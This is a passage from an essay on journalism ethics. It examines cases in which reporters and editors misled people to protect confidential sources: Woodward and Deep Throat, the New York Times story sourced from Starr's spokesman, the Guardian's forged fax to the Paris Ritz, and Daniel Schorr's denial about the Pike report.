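The American Spectator called Woodward's loyalty to Felt understandable but his lying "disturbing". It argued that he had a duty not to help others identify his source, but no duty to help the source cover his tracks. It also accused him of lying to his readers. His denial to Cohen was private, so that charge applies to it only indirectly, through its effect on what Cohen told his own readers.

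Noah thought journalists should always be truthful, "even about the most trivial things", since they criticise officials for trivial lies. When the interviewer suggested that a reporter who would mislead people for a source might encourage other sources to come forward, Noah replied that sources who want misdirection are "asking for too much." His position is easy to apply, and it would have let Cohen publish.

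Brian Montopoli made a narrower objection in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Mythic Figures Dissolve, Mortal Men Emerge* (2005). He wrote that the reporters had to protect Felt but could have left out true details instead of inventing false ones. Leaving out the cigarettes would hardly have exposed Felt, and one fabrication in a nonfiction book makes readers doubt the rest. If the reporters did invent the smoking, this criticism seems right, because they were not answering a question and nobody would have noticed if they had left it out.

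The objection is weaker against the lie to Cohen, because Woodward could not simply leave something out. Cohen had the right name and meant to print it. Felt had been a public suspect since 1974, but he would have found it much harder to dismiss a column by one of Woodward's own colleagues that cited the initials as evidence. This is the best defence of the lie, and a fairly strong one.

It is less clear how much the lie helped Felt. A jury still convicted him in November 1980. His sentence was a $5,000 fine, and Reagan later pardoned him. Exposure might have turned jurors against him, or made Reagan, a Republican, slower to pardon the man who had helped bring down Nixon, but it could also have won him some sympathy.

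Woodward may have had an option that was more honest than lying, though riskier for Felt. Ben Bradlee, the *Post*'s executive editor, had known Felt's name since shortly after Nixon resigned and could have stopped the column. Cohen, and perhaps a few others at the newspaper, would then have learned that the guess was right. But Cohen was a journalist too and might have kept the secret if Woodward had explained about the trial.

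The reporters had also helped to create the problem, and Woodward might never have needed to lie if they had said less about their source. If they had kept to Felt's original terms, there would have been no Deep Throat for Cohen to identify. Woodward had been indiscreet from the beginning. James Mann, who worked with him at the *Post* in 1972, recalled him speaking repeatedly of "my source at the FBI", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 20 Years, 'Deep Throat' Mystery Is Revived* (1992). Holland thinks Woodward or Bernstein also hinted to another *Post* reporter that the source was at the FBI, for an article published in June 1973, though Woodward said the article "does not ring a bell".

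Woodward understood his promise broadly, as a promise about what would happen to the source. He told Gross that reporters need to be able to say to a source, "You're never going to get in trouble for talking to me." *Deep Throat, and His Motive*, Fred Brown's case study for the Society of Professional Journalists, reports that most journalists consider the protection of Deep Throat "an example of journalism at its finest." Brown does not discuss the lie to Cohen, so we can't infer from this praise whether they would approve of it.

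### Seymour Hersh on speech and print

Seymour Hersh, the investigative reporter who exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, has defended altering details when he speaks but not when he writes. In an April 2005 *New York* magazine article by Chris Suellentrop, quoted in Lead and Gold's *Seymour Hersh* (2005), he said he sometimes changes "events, dates, and places in a certain way to protect people." He added, "I can't fudge what I write. But I can certainly fudge what I say."

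Hersh was talking mostly about speeches and radio appearances, where he often described unpublished discoveries. According to the part of the article reproduced by Miriam's Ideas (2005), he usually warned audiences first with a remark such as "I'm just talking now, I'm not writing". That gave listeners a reason to be careful, but they couldn't tell from it which details he had changed, and other reporters still hurried to confirm what he had said.

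By Hersh's standard, Woodward was allowed to lie to Cohen but not to invent a cigarette in *All the President's Men*. Many of Woodward's critics would agree at least about the cigarette. But a journalist's spoken words often end up in print. *Playboy* published what Woodward told Lukas, and fourteen years later his answer helped steer Noah away from the FBI. Cohen also rewrote his column after Woodward lied to him.

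## The New York Times and the Starr inquiry, 1999: misleading readers about a source

Seymour Hersh said he could alter details when he spoke but not when he wrote. *The New York Times* misled its readers about a source in print, in a front-page story on 31 January 1999. The story led to a court case in which a federal judge described in detail what the source had told the reporter.

Don Van Natta Jr.'s story *Starr Is Sure He Has Constitutional Authority to Indict Clinton in Office* appeared during President Bill Clinton's impeachment trial in the Senate. It reported that Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel investigating Clinton, believed he could seek an indictment of a sitting president. Van Natta attributed this to "several associates" of Starr and used "associate" or "associates" for his sources about twenty times. He also wrote that Starr's spokesman, Charles Bakaly, "declined to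 discuss the matter", and quoted him as saying that the office would not discuss its plans "in any way, shape or form."

In fact, Bakaly had discussed the matter with Van Natta in three meetings and 24 phone calls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Starr Aide Cleared in Lewinsky Story*.

### What Bakaly told the reporter

Chief Judge Norma Holloway Johnson reconstructed these conversations in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* (2000). When the two men first met, on 11 January, Van Natta admitted that he had little more than speculation. Bakaly decided to "take a risk" and keep talking, hoping for an article that would help the office. He wanted to "set the stage" for its future work, which might include prosecuting Clinton whatever the Senate decided.

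By 21 January Van Natta had also learned that Starr had concluded he could indict a sitting president, that some of Starr's prosecutors wanted to do so after the Senate trial, and that Starr's lawyers had been studying the Watergate prosecutors' records at the National Archives. Van Natta said this information came from people outside the office. Bakaly tried to steer him towards the history, and had his secretary fax him an internal memorandum, with the identifying marks removed, that collected Watergate-era arguments about whether to indict President Nixon.

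On 27 January Starr's lawyers held a strictly confidential meeting and took a straw vote on four options. They could indict Clinton and delay his trial until he left office, indict him under seal, wait to indict him until after he left office, or not indict him. The next day Van Natta listed the same four options to Bakaly, who confirmed that these were the options.

Bakaly was alarmed by how much Van Natta, the reporter, knew. "I don't want to get burnt," he told him. He asked Van Natta to attribute the sensitive information to people outside the office, and urged him to print the statement that the office would not discuss its plans, because he thought it would deflect suspicion from himself.

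Van Natta printed the statement but did not write that his sources were outside the office. "Associates of Mr. Starr" was a vague but accurate description of Bakaly, but "outside the office" would have been false for any information he had supplied.

The article didn't disguise Bakaly well anyway. Van Natta had the final version faxed to Bakaly's home the day before publication, and Bakaly immediately recognised himself as the "associate" who said, "Ken has proven he is immune to polls." He later told the FBI that this was "a dead giveaway" to knowledgeable readers.

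### Confirming a fact by not denying it

Bakaly always said that he had not confirmed the two most sensitive claims, about Starr's conclusion and about the prosecutors who wanted an indictment. But he admitted to the FBI, under oath, that he might have confirmed both by accident, "by not explicitly denying them." Johnson found no express confirmation, but she concluded that the conversations had led Van Natta to believe his information was accurate.

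Bakaly had tried to neither confirm nor deny, but this failed because he was inconsistent. He had told Van Natta to bring him any information first so he could check it, and had warned him not to rely on people who were no longer close to the office. Because Bakaly had offered to correct mistakes, Van Natta could learn a lot when he didn't correct something.

Suppose Van Natta thought a tip had a 50% chance of being true. If Bakaly denies false tips four times out of five and never denies true ones, his silence raises the chance to about 83%. If he denies every false tip, his silence makes Van Natta certain that the tip is true. If he never denies anything, the chance stays at 50%.

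This is elimination questioning with facts about the source instead of names. Marsh, the invented reporter, could make the same mistake with Dunn even if she refused to discuss any of the six engineers. If she told him that her source had not been at the March meeting and had not seen the budget, then went quiet when he guessed that the source worked nights, her silence would give away something about Pell.

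Bakaly also gave a hint when he told Van Natta that Starr relied "quite a bit" on the advice of William Kelley, a law professor who had concluded that a sitting president could be indicted. Johnson thought Bakaly was clearly trying to suggest that Starr agreed with Kelley, but she would not base a criminal conviction on an "unelaborated hint." Such a hint is the reverse of a misleading truth, because Bakaly used a true statement to pass on something he could later deny having said.

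### From the leak motion to the acquittal

The day after the story appeared, Clinton's lawyers asked Johnson to order Starr's office to show why she should not hold it in contempt for leaking grand jury secrets. They had to show that the article disclosed matters before the grand jury and suggested that its sources included government lawyers or their agents, so the attribution was legally important. A court official was already investigating whether Starr's office was the source of 24 earlier stories, CBS News reported.

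Bakaly went on television that day and said, "It's not our story." He also told Donald Bucklin, the office's outside lawyer, that he was not one of the "associates" in the article. This was another false denial by a source about his own role. According to Salon's *Ironic twist*, Bakaly also brought other people under suspicion by speculating to Bucklin about who the leakers were and mentioning Bruce Udolf, a former prosecutor in the office, and Ronald Rotunda, a law professor who advised it.

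On 9 February the office filed its reply, with a sworn declaration from Bakaly. He said that he had "refused to confirm or comment" on what Starr or the office was thinking, and that Van Natta had assured him that his sources were outside the office. To support his account before the judge, Bakaly also cited the statement that Van Natta had printed at his urging, which had been meant to deflect suspicion.

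In a draft of Bakaly's declaration, Bucklin had written that Bakaly refused to give Van Natta "any information" beyond a remark about other reporters' stories. Bakaly changed this to say that he gave none about the office's "intentions," and removed a claim that two documents were the only information he had provided. These changes made the declaration more accurate, but it still gave the impression that he was not one of the "associates".

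The FBI interviewed Bakaly in late February, and he admitted much more. On 8 March the office withdrew the declaration, along with its argument that the office was not the source, and Starr forced Bakaly to resign that month. On 25 March Johnson ordered the office and Bakaly to answer for the leak, and Bakaly to answer for the declaration as well.

In September an appeals court dismissed the case against the office. It ruled that the leak had not broken the secrecy rule, because the article had revealed only the prosecutors' internal deliberations, not grand jury matters. Bakaly was still accused of lying about the leak. The Justice Department prosecuted him for criminal contempt, and Johnson tried him without a jury in July 2000. He could have gone to prison for six months.

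At the trial, Bakaly conceded that the declaration implied "that I had not provided any information for the article, and I did," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Starr Aide Admits Statement Misled Judge*. He blamed Bucklin for leaving out some of the additions he had suggested. Bucklin testified that he left them out because fuller information would have given Clinton's lawyer more to use against the office.

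Johnson acquitted Bakaly on 6 October. She called the declaration "at best, misleading," but the prosecutors had not proved any statement in it false, and a literally true statement is not perjury.

Van Natta never confirmed or denied Bakaly's account, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Starr spokesman acquitted of contempt for role in news story* (2000). So the evidence about their conversations comes mostly from Bakaly, who had misled his own colleagues. But the most important parts of his account are probably true, because they are admissions that embarrassed him and led to him losing his job.

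### Quotations from 1974

Johnson directed her harshest criticism at a different part of the story. Van Natta had written that one argument for indicting Clinton was that "prosecutors should pay no heed to considerations of national interest," and attributed those words to an associate of Starr. They came verbatim from the memorandum that Bakaly had faxed, where they summarised an argument among the Watergate prosecutors. Van Natta also credited an associate with a passage from those prosecutors' official report, published in 1975.

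In footnote 3 of her opinion, Johnson wrote that these old quotations had been "falsely described as present day debates" within Starr's office. She called this "fraudulent attribution" and "journalistic sleight of hand."

She worried about its effect on courts as well as readers. At the first stage of a leak case, a judge often has no evidence about the sources except the attribution in the article. If a reporter takes words from a published history and attributes them to someone close to a prosecutor, the judge may order that prosecutor's office to answer for a leak that never happened.

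Johnson said only that this could have affected her decision. It probably didn't, because her March 1999 order relied on a different passage, about the prosecutors who wanted to indict Clinton, and the office had already dropped its argument about the attribution. *Judge Johnson vs. the New York Times* (Washington Examiner, 2000), a *Weekly Standard* article, blamed the false quotations for starting the case. That seems wrong, since the excerpts Clinton's lawyers cited did not include them.

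"Fraudulent" may also be a little strong. Van Natta told readers that the passage from the 1975 report expressed a view held by Watergate prosecutors, and he correctly attributed a third quotation to one of them. One of Starr's lawyers had compiled the memorandum, so somebody in the office had evidently considered these arguments. Still, readers would have believed that people around Starr had said these things to a reporter that week.

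The false attribution did nothing to protect Bakaly. Van Natta could have truthfully attributed the quotations to the Watergate prosecutors' report and to histories of the period, without pointing to anyone. By attributing them to an associate of Starr, he drew more attention to Starr's office.

### "Declined to discuss the matter"

The sentence about Bakaly is much closer to a lie told to protect a source. Johnson's footnote is not about this sentence, although she found that Bakaly had wanted the accompanying quotation as protection. David Tell of *The Weekly Standard* treated the two faults separately in the Washington Examiner's *Unreliable Sources*. He wrote that Bakaly said he had agreed to talk only if Van Natta made it look as though Bakaly had kept quiet. If that was true, Tell concluded, Van Natta had reported something he knew to be false.

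Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, later made a similar charge in *Federal judge blasted Her Way co-author Van Natta for "fraudulent attribution"* (2007). Neither critic was neutral, since Media Matters was attacking a book about Hillary Clinton that Van Natta had co-written, and Tell wrote for a conservative magazine. But they had opposite political sympathies and reached much the same conclusion.

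Van Natta made a false statement of his own when he wrote that Bakaly "declined to discuss the matter." He then quoted Bakaly accurately, but both men knew that the quotation would mislead readers.

Most readers would have taken "declined to discuss" at face value, and Bakaly wanted the disclaimer because he expected people to do so. A sympathetic editor might reply that the phrase is newspaper shorthand for declining to discuss something on the record, and some people in Washington probably read it that way. Bakaly may also have declined to comment on the two most sensitive claims, but Van Natta wrote that he declined to discuss "the matter," and then quoted him anonymously on how Starr would decide it.

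### What newsrooms forbid

The Associated Press, the American news agency, has a rule for almost exactly this situation. Its *Telling the Story* says that journalists "must not say that a person declined comment" when the story already quotes that person anonymously. The rule was already in *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2006), along with a promise not to "knowingly introduce false information" into anything meant for publication.

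AP also warns potential sources, in Tom Kent's *What to expect when you're interviewed by AP*, that if it quotes them anonymously, it can't also quote them in the same story as refusing to comment. A source who has read this knows before the interview that AP won't give her the disclaimer Bakaly wanted.

Reuters (2015) has a broader rule, telling its journalists to "never deliberately mislead in our sourcing" and not to quote a source saying one thing on the record and something contradictory on background. The rule would have prohibited Bakaly's quotation as well as Van Natta's sentence, because Bakaly was saying publicly that the office would not discuss its plans while privately discussing them.

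Michael Oreskes, the Washington bureau chief of *The New York Times*, told an interviewer in July 2000 that it was "absolutely" against the paper's policy to print anything untrue or misleading, but he would not discuss the sourcing of any particular story. This general policy covers the sentence about Bakaly, but a reporter under pressure from a source can overlook it more easily than a rule that specifies the exact words.

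Other rules cover how reporters describe sources. NPR, the American public radio network, will withhold a name but does not use pseudonyms, "because those are made up," according to its *Who said that?* (2025). In Britain, Press Gazette reported advice against attributing information to "friends of" a person when the phrase is a "transparent reference to the actual source." "Associates of Mr. Starr" had a similar weakness when the associate was Starr's own spokesman. AP also tells reporters to say when a quotation comes from a written document. If Van Natta had followed that rule, he would not have invented speakers for the Watergate quotations.

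Journalists do not always follow these rules. In a memo reproduced in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources* (2010), the *Times*'s standards editor, Phil Corbett, said that editors had agreed, "yet again, that we often stray from our own guidelines." Around the same time, a letter writer in Poynter's *Romenesko Letters* complained that *The Washington Post* did not make its sourcing policies public. In 2016, the *Times* began requiring a top editor to approve every use of an anonymous source, according to Poynter (2016).

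### Why not lie to readers if it hides the source?

A false "declined to comment" can hide a source better than an honest story. Suppose Marsh calls all six engineers before publishing her story about the lead tests. Five refuse to comment, and Pell talks anonymously. If Marsh reports that the other five declined and doesn't mention Pell, Dunn can work out who talked. Writing that all six declined would prevent this.

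AP's rule forbids the second version, but Marsh doesn't have to write the first. She can leave out all six refusals, the printed equivalent of uniform refusal. This may still harm Pell, because if Marsh's newspaper normally reports who declined to comment, Dunn may notice the omission. A story about Starr's office with no comment from his spokesman would have looked odd too, though Van Natta could have asked Starr for a statement instead.

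There are good reasons to accept this drawback. Woodward lied to one man, who was about to publish the name of Woodward's source. A reporter who lies in print deceives everyone who relies on the story, not only the people hunting for her source, and most of those readers have no interest in exposing anyone.

These readers may also lose information that matters more than the source's name. During the president's trial in the Senate, Starr's spokesman, Bakaly, was trying to prepare the public for a possible prosecution of the president. Anyone who believed Van Natta's sentence would have thought that Starr's office was keeping quiet while other people leaked. AP tells reporters to describe an anonymous source's motive when it is relevant, and Bakaly's plainly was. Van Natta could not have described it without contradicting his statement that Bakaly had declined to talk.

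A lie in print is also hard to correct. AP and Reuters both promise to correct their errors promptly, but a reporter who admits that someone did not really decline to comment reveals that he was her source. She has to leave the false statement uncorrected for as long as she keeps her promise of confidentiality. The *Times* no longer had this excuse after Bakaly admitted his role in open court. Yet its report of his acquittal left out Johnson's criticism of its own story, according to the *Weekly Standard* article about her ruling. The paper had been more willing to defend Bakaly, calling his prosecution a "witch hunt" in an editorial that July, which is quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *New York Times springs to the defense of Kenneth Starr's former spokesman* (2000).

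Like Marsh's "no" to Dunn, the lie also works less well once people know that reporters tell it. *Best practice*, the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's guide to reporting refusals, calls "declined to comment" "factual and non-judgmental." If newspapers also print it about people who did talk, it can no longer clear those who didn't. Investigators may already disbelieve such statements. Starr's office asked for the FBI's help the day after one appeared in the *Times*, and Bakaly confessed within four weeks.

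Van Natta probably didn't need to print the disclaimer. Bakaly might have stopped talking to him if he had refused, but *Salon* reported that almost all the important details came from other people. The story's account of the legal advice was also sound. Axios (2017) reported that the *Times* had obtained Rotunda's old memorandum to Starr, in which he concluded that a grand jury could indict a sitting president. Without Bakaly, the *Times* would have lost a remark about opinion polls, some confirmation, and a convenient summary of what lawyers had said about Nixon. A reporter would find it harder to refuse if a whistleblower who was the only source for an important story insisted on the same disclaimer. Under AP's rule, the reporter would have to persuade her to accept a different form of protection or give up the story.

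## The Guardian's forged fax to the Paris Ritz: a false trail to hide a source

Like Don Van Natta, Peter Preston, the editor of the British newspaper *The Guardian*, misled people to hide a source, but he used a forged letter instead of a few words of attribution in a story. The letter carried a government minister's name and the copied signature of a civil servant who had nothing to do with the story.

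### The hotel bill

In October 1993 Mohamed Al-Fayed, who owned the Paris Ritz and the London department store Harrods, telephoned Preston about Jonathan Aitken, the minister in charge of defence procurement. Aitken had stayed at the hotel in September, and Al-Fayed said that a Saudi businessman, Said Ayas, had paid the bill. Stephen Glover explained in The Spectator's *In praise of the Roundhead who exposed the warped Cavalier* that such a payment would have seriously breached the government's rules.

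Aitken said that his wife had paid. A year later he gave a more complicated account, which Cohen (1994) reported in *Members' Interests*. He said that Ayas's nephew had paid half the bill by mistake, that he had repaid the nephew in February 1994 when he found out, and that his wife had paid the rest in cash.

Al-Fayed had reasons to want to embarrass ministers. A government report had concluded that he and his brother lied about their origins and wealth when they bought Harrods, and the government had refused his brother citizenship, according to Roth. He also had a reason to stay anonymous, since hoteliers don't normally show newspapers their guests' bills.

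### A request from the minister's office

Preston wanted a copy of the bill and thought of a way for the hotel to send it without Al-Fayed appearing to be involved. Al-Fayed agreed. The newspaper stuck the House of Commons letterhead from one of Aitken's letters onto a page asking the Ritz for the bill. The wording suggested the request came from Aitken's private secretary, a senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, and someone copied the secretary's signature. MPs later described this in a debate recorded in Hansard, the official report of Parliament. The newspaper faxed the page to Paris and got the bill. Preston liked to call it the "cod fax", "cod" being British slang for a fake.

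Anyone who later asked the hotel how *The Guardian* got the bill would find a request on file that appeared to come from Aitken's office. This was misdirection, like Marsh leaving Crane's business card where Dunn's deputy would see it, except that Preston had to forge the evidence.

The fax could deceive Al-Fayed's employees, although it didn't deceive him. In the Commons debate, Andrew Robathan, a Conservative MP, said he could not understand why an editor would need to deceive Al-Fayed's staff with Al-Fayed's help. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, admitted that his own answer would be "tangential". The fax was most likely meant to spare the staff from lying for Al-Fayed. If Aitken complained, they could truthfully say that they had answered a request on Commons paper.

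The fax could hide Al-Fayed's role only if somebody believed something false, but Preston and some of his defenders played down the deception. "There was clearly no intention to deceive," Preston said after the debate, according to The Independent's *Commons grilling for editor in Aitken row*. The newspaper called the fax an easily detectable forgery. Alex Carlile, a Liberal Democrat MP, thought it inexcusable but said it "deceived nobody".

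A forgery can be easy to detect and still hide a source. According to a hostile column, The Spectator's *The Aitken case* (1998), the fax gave a *Guardian* number for the reply, so anyone who checked the number would have realised that the fax was forged. They would probably have concluded that the newspaper had tricked the hotel, and would have had no reason to suspect the owner.

The civil servant was safer if people saw through the fax. If Aitken had believed the request was genuine and then learned that a newspaper had the bill, he would naturally have suspected his private secretary of leaking it. The return number might have cleared the secretary quickly, but only if somebody checked it. Carlile considered the copied signature worse than the misuse of the Commons heading, because the civil servant was "entirely innocent". Al-Fayed could consent to a trick on his own hotel, but not on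 behalf of the secretary or Aitken, and nobody asked either of them.

### The Commons and the Privileges Committee

Preston published a long article about the bill in May 1994. The Spectator (1994) noted in a profile of him that the article did not make Al-Fayed's part in the story clear. The Ritz then told Aitken that it had received a fraudulent fax in his name. Aitken replied on 11 May that he was taking legal advice but planned to "stay cool". Preston said the prime minister's office warned him on 18 May about "the margins of criminality."

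Up to this point the false trail had arguably worked. Aitken knew there had been a trick, but the hotel looked like its victim.

*The Sunday Telegraph* revealed the fax at the end of October, during a wider scandal about Conservative politicians and money. On 31 October the Speaker of the Commons, Betty Boothroyd, announced an inquiry, and more than 100 Conservative MPs signed a motion calling for Preston's dismissal, according to The Independent's *Benn to defy Commons secrecy*. Preston resigned from the Press Complaints Commission, the newspaper industry's own regulator, on 1 November, as Macintyre (1994) reported in *Sleaze inquiry slides into disarray*.

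The next day Preston sat in the press gallery while MPs debated whether to refer the matter to the Privileges Committee, which investigates abuses of Parliament's rights. Roger Gale, a Conservative, said that the guardian angel of the public interest had turned out to be "the whore from hell". Hardly anyone defended the fax itself. Ann Taylor, who led for Labour, called Preston wrong and foolish, and argued that doctors, lawyers and anyone else who receives a letter on Commons paper must be able to believe it is genuine. Many opponents of the referral thought Parliament would seem to be punishing an editor for asking awkward questions. MPs approved the referral by 313 votes to 38.

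Preston defended the forgery by saying "I have done this only to protect my source", and that Al-Fayed had known about it and consented. He could say this because Al-Fayed was by then publicly challenging Aitken's story under his own name. If Al-Fayed had still wanted anonymity, Preston could not have used his best defence without breaking his promise. An editor who refuses to discuss a source avoids this problem because he has no forgery to explain.

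The committee was still gathering evidence in July 1995, when it called Al-Fayed. Brown (1995), in *Al-Fayed to testify on Aitken*, reported that Conservative members wanted to limit him to the subject of the fax. The committee found Preston and the newspaper "guilty of unwise and improper conduct" but did not punish them. The Independent's *'Guardian' editor in Aitken fax apology* reported that the committee accepted Preston's apology, in which he called the trick "stupid and discourteous", and his promise not to repeat it.

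The committee's finding is weak evidence about the ethics of protecting sources. In her statement of 1 November, printed in Hansard (1994), the Speaker had said the essential issue was that a letter had been sent in an MP's name. Peter Bottomley, a Conservative, pointed out in the debate that MPs were not considering the civil servant's signature. If Preston had instead forged a letter from Ayas's company, the committee would probably have had nothing to investigate.

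The opinion of other journalists is more relevant. Denis MacShane, a Labour MP and former president of the National Union of Journalists, voted against the referral but said that every journalist he had spoken to since the affair became public thought Preston was wrong.

### What a refusal would have left exposed

Preston could have taken the bill from Al-Fayed and refused to say where he got it. Glover thought Preston should have insisted on this, since the owner of a hotel can ask for a copy of any bill. In *Sound and fury*, a letter to *The Spectator* written after the 1997 election, Al-Fayed said the fax was Preston's idea and that he himself would have supplied the documents anyway, "despite the personal and commercial risks to me."

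This was easy to say by 1997. The hostile *Spectator* column reported that three of Al-Fayed's advisers had opposed supplying the bill because it would damage the hotel's reputation, and that Al-Fayed then accepted Preston's scheme. But according to Cohen, Al-Fayed or his employees had already supplied other documents, so Al-Fayed may well have been telling the truth. In that case, Preston gave his source more protection than he required.

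The forgery also protected the hotel. Few people could have had a copy of the bill apart from the Aitkens, whoever paid it and the staff of the Ritz. The Aitkens and their Saudi friends had no obvious reason to give it to a newspaper, so a refusal to name the source would have left most people suspecting a leak from the hotel. Aitken might also have thought of Al-Fayed's quarrel with the government. The forged fax supplied another explanation, that the newspaper had fooled an honest clerk.

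This is an advantage over refusing, though it mainly protected a rich man's business. Al-Fayed was unlikely to lose his livelihood, and he soon revealed the secret himself. By 31 October 1994 he was telling the press what a Ritz cashier had said to him about who paid.

Preston may have been especially anxious about sources because of what happened to Sarah Tisdall, a Foreign Office clerk. In 1983 she anonymously sent *The Guardian* documents about the arrival of American cruise missiles in Britain. The government demanded the documents back, and Preston handed them over. They led investigators to Tisdall, and she went to prison. "I still blame myself," he wrote in 2005, according to The Independent's *Peter Preston*.

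The Spectator's profile connected the two cases. In Tisdall's, Preston failed his source by handing over evidence, which shows that an editor can expose a source without naming them. But he could have avoided repeating that mistake without forging a fax. George Galloway, a Labour MP, found it implausible that Al-Fayed, who was much richer and more powerful than Tisdall, needed more protection than she had received.

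### The cost to the newspaper

The forgery gave Aitken's allies a way to avoid the question of who had paid the bill. The Independent's *When the minister has to face the fax* later called it "the substitute issue". The row gave Aitken some respite in the week he most needed it, and even Labour MPs who wanted answers from him had to begin by condemning Preston.

Preston gave up the editorship in 1995, after almost twenty years. Glover thought the fax "probably finally did for him", but that Preston was vulnerable for other reasons too. The authorities did not prosecute Preston, although David Wilshire, the MP who brought the complaint to the Commons, had also reported him to the police.

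The forgery may have made *The Guardian* vulnerable even before it became public. Dalyell suspected that ministers had kept quiet about it since May so that they could use it to put pressure on the paper. He offered no proof and called his own suspicion "unworthy". But Aitken and the government did know about the forgery for more than five months, and Al-Fayed had known from the start, so Preston was relying on both his source and the people he was investigating to keep quiet. If he had refused to identify his source instead, neither would have had a forgery to reveal.

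### The case for Preston

The story was plainly in the public interest, because a minister responsible for buying weapons appeared to have let a Saudi businessman pay his hotel bill and then given a false account of it. MPs pointed out that press codes of conduct, including the journalists' union's, allowed subterfuge in such cases.

The public interest in the bill could justify a trick to obtain it only if *The Guardian* needed one, and it didn't, because the hotel's owner, Al-Fayed, was on its side. Preston needed the trick to disguise where the bill came from, but the passages that MPs cited were about obtaining information. He can still argue that sources like Al-Fayed won't come forward without such a disguise, though Al-Fayed's letter suggests that he would have.

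Preston's choice of whom to deceive gives him a better defence. He sent the false evidence to a hotel whose owner had agreed to receive it, and he did not print it as fact. Cohen reported that Preston had always admitted to some "modest subterfuge" in checking the story, so his readers knew he had used some trick, whereas Van Natta's had no warning that "declined to discuss the matter" was untrue. Preston's fax would have been much less objectionable if he had invented a letterhead and a signature instead of borrowing real ones, although a hotel might not have sent a guest's bill to a stranger.

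Aitken was also in a poor position to complain. He had been a journalist himself, and Dalyell read to the Commons from his book *Officially Secret*, about a leaked report on the Biafran war. In it, Aitken described writing to a general who had shown him a copy. He promised to lie if anyone asked, saying he would "know nothing whatever of the existence of your copy." To protect other contacts, he ended the letter by giving the general the false impression that he did not know how another man had got the report. Dalyell said he had never seen the case for protecting sources put more eloquently.

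Aitken resigned from the cabinet in July 1995 to fight a libel action against *The Guardian*. The case collapsed in 1997 because of evidence that began with the Ritz's log of calls Aitken made from his room, which Al-Fayed had given the newspaper without any forged request. A lawyer noticed a call to a hotel in the Swiss village of Villars. The hotel had since closed, but a reporter spent three days going through the records in its basement and found that Aitken's wife had been staying there on the day she was supposed to have paid the bill in Paris. Aitken later went to prison for perjury.

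## Daniel Schorr and the BALCO reporters: staying silent while others are blamed

Peter Preston risked getting an innocent civil servant blamed for a leak by forging a letter. A reporter can also leave innocent people under suspicion just by keeping quiet. In 1976 Daniel Schorr, a correspondent for the American network CBS, denied leaking a secret report, and suspicion fell on a colleague. In 2004 two reporters at the *San Francisco Chronicle* told no known lies, but said nothing when their source told a judge that the government was responsible for a leak he had made himself.

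### Schorr's denial

Early in 1976 Schorr obtained a draft report on the CIA and FBI by a House committee chaired by Otis Pike. He described its findings on CBS and held it up to the camera. On 29 January the full House voted to keep the report secret. Schorr came to believe he might have the only copy outside the government, and decided somebody should print the whole text.

Schorr recalled in C-SPAN's *Staying Tuned* (2001) that CBS owned two publishing houses but was not going to publish the report. So he asked the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an organisation that defends journalists, to help him find a publisher. An intermediary brought him an offer from Clay Felker, the publisher of *The Village Voice*, a New York weekly. The *Voice* printed the report on 11 February in a 24-page supplement.

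Reporters immediately asked everyone involved how the *Voice* had got its copy. Felker joked that it had landed on the back doorstep in a basket. The trustees of the Reporters Committee agreed on "no comment", and the editor of the *Voice* declined to answer questions. Only Schorr issued a flat denial. "I had no connection with it," he said, according to Claiborne and Stern's *Washington Post* article, *'Voice' Melodrama*. He also said he did not know how the *Voice* had acquired the copy.

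These denials were false. He also said, truthfully but misleadingly, that he had not discussed the matter with Felker. By his own later account, they had dealt with each other only through the intermediary.

Few readers can have believed Schorr's denial. He told the *Post* he was obliged "to deny on the record that I have a copy of the report", but he had already told a colleague on CBS radio that he had one. He had also admitted it to an editor at the *Post*, in a conversation he considered off the record, though both men agreed that neither had said it was. Claiborne and Stern printed all of this, and reported that other people familiar with the leak said he had been instrumental in it.

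Schorr later said he had stayed anonymous to give his own source "an extra layer of protection". The idea had some logic, since Congress can't question a reporter about his source if it doesn't know which reporter to question. But he had already shown the title page on national television, so any investigator would have started with him. "I guess I was boasting," he told the *Post* about that broadcast.

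Schorr identified himself as the source within about two days. In a statement reported in The New York Times' *Schorr Is Source of Leaked Report* (1976), he said he felt obliged to do so because recent news reports had created "misleading impressions" about how the *Voice* got the document. His own denial in the *Post* had contributed to those impressions.

### The suspicion of Lesley Stahl

Before Schorr admitted leaking the report, people at CBS had begun to wonder whether Lesley Stahl, another correspondent in the Washington bureau, had done it. Aaron Latham, who wrote the introduction to the report in the *Voice*, was often at the office waiting for her to finish work. CBS staff had photocopied the report in the newsroom, so either of them could have taken a copy.

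Schorr told C-SPAN that as soon as he realised where the speculation was going, he went to the bureau chief and told him to "cut that out". Schorr said the bureau chief would soon know who was responsible, but that he needed to talk to a lawyer first. He said he had made clear within 24 hours that he was responsible.

Roger Mudd, also a CBS correspondent, remembered it very differently. He wrote in his autobiography that Schorr had personally spread the rumour that Stahl was the leaker. If so, this was a particularly unpleasant kind of misdirection, because it gave CBS the name of an innocent colleague.

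Laurence Stern, one of the two *Post* reporters, had made a similar accusation within a few months of the affair. He wrote that on the day the *Voice* published the report, Schorr asked Sanford Socolow, who ran the bureau, whether they should check where Stahl and Latham had been the previous Friday, when, according to Stern, CBS was copying the report. Schorr replied in the Columbia Journalism Review (1976) that nobody was copying the report that Friday and that Felker already had it by then. He said the colleague he was accused of blaming had been mainly out of town, and asked why he would have tried to frame anyone when Stern had told him that the *Post* would expose him the next morning.

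The last of these is his best argument, though it works only if Stern had warned him before the conversation with Socolow. The argument about dates is weaker because it suggests that Stern misunderstood why Schorr would ask about Friday, but not that Schorr never asked. According to the *Post*, Felker sent someone to Washington for the report on or soon after the Thursday, so Friday would have been a sensible day to ask about. On the other hand, Mudd was writing decades later, and he and Stern may both have heard the story from the same person at CBS. Schorr probably did say something that encouraged the suspicion, but the evidence is too weak to be confident.

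Even Schorr's own version reflects badly on him. When people believe a denial, they suspect whoever is left, as they did after Woodward's, and very few people besides Schorr could have taken the report out of the CBS bureau. Stahl wrote in her autobiography that she was "flabbergasted" and that executives were deciding what to do with her. Nora Ephron reported that Stahl considered suing Schorr for slander.

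Schorr could have spared her this without exposing his source. He had lied about his own part in the leak, and when he finally admitted it, nobody learned who had given him the report. A reporter asked to clear an innocent suspect usually can't do so with as little risk to the source.

### Schorr's refusal

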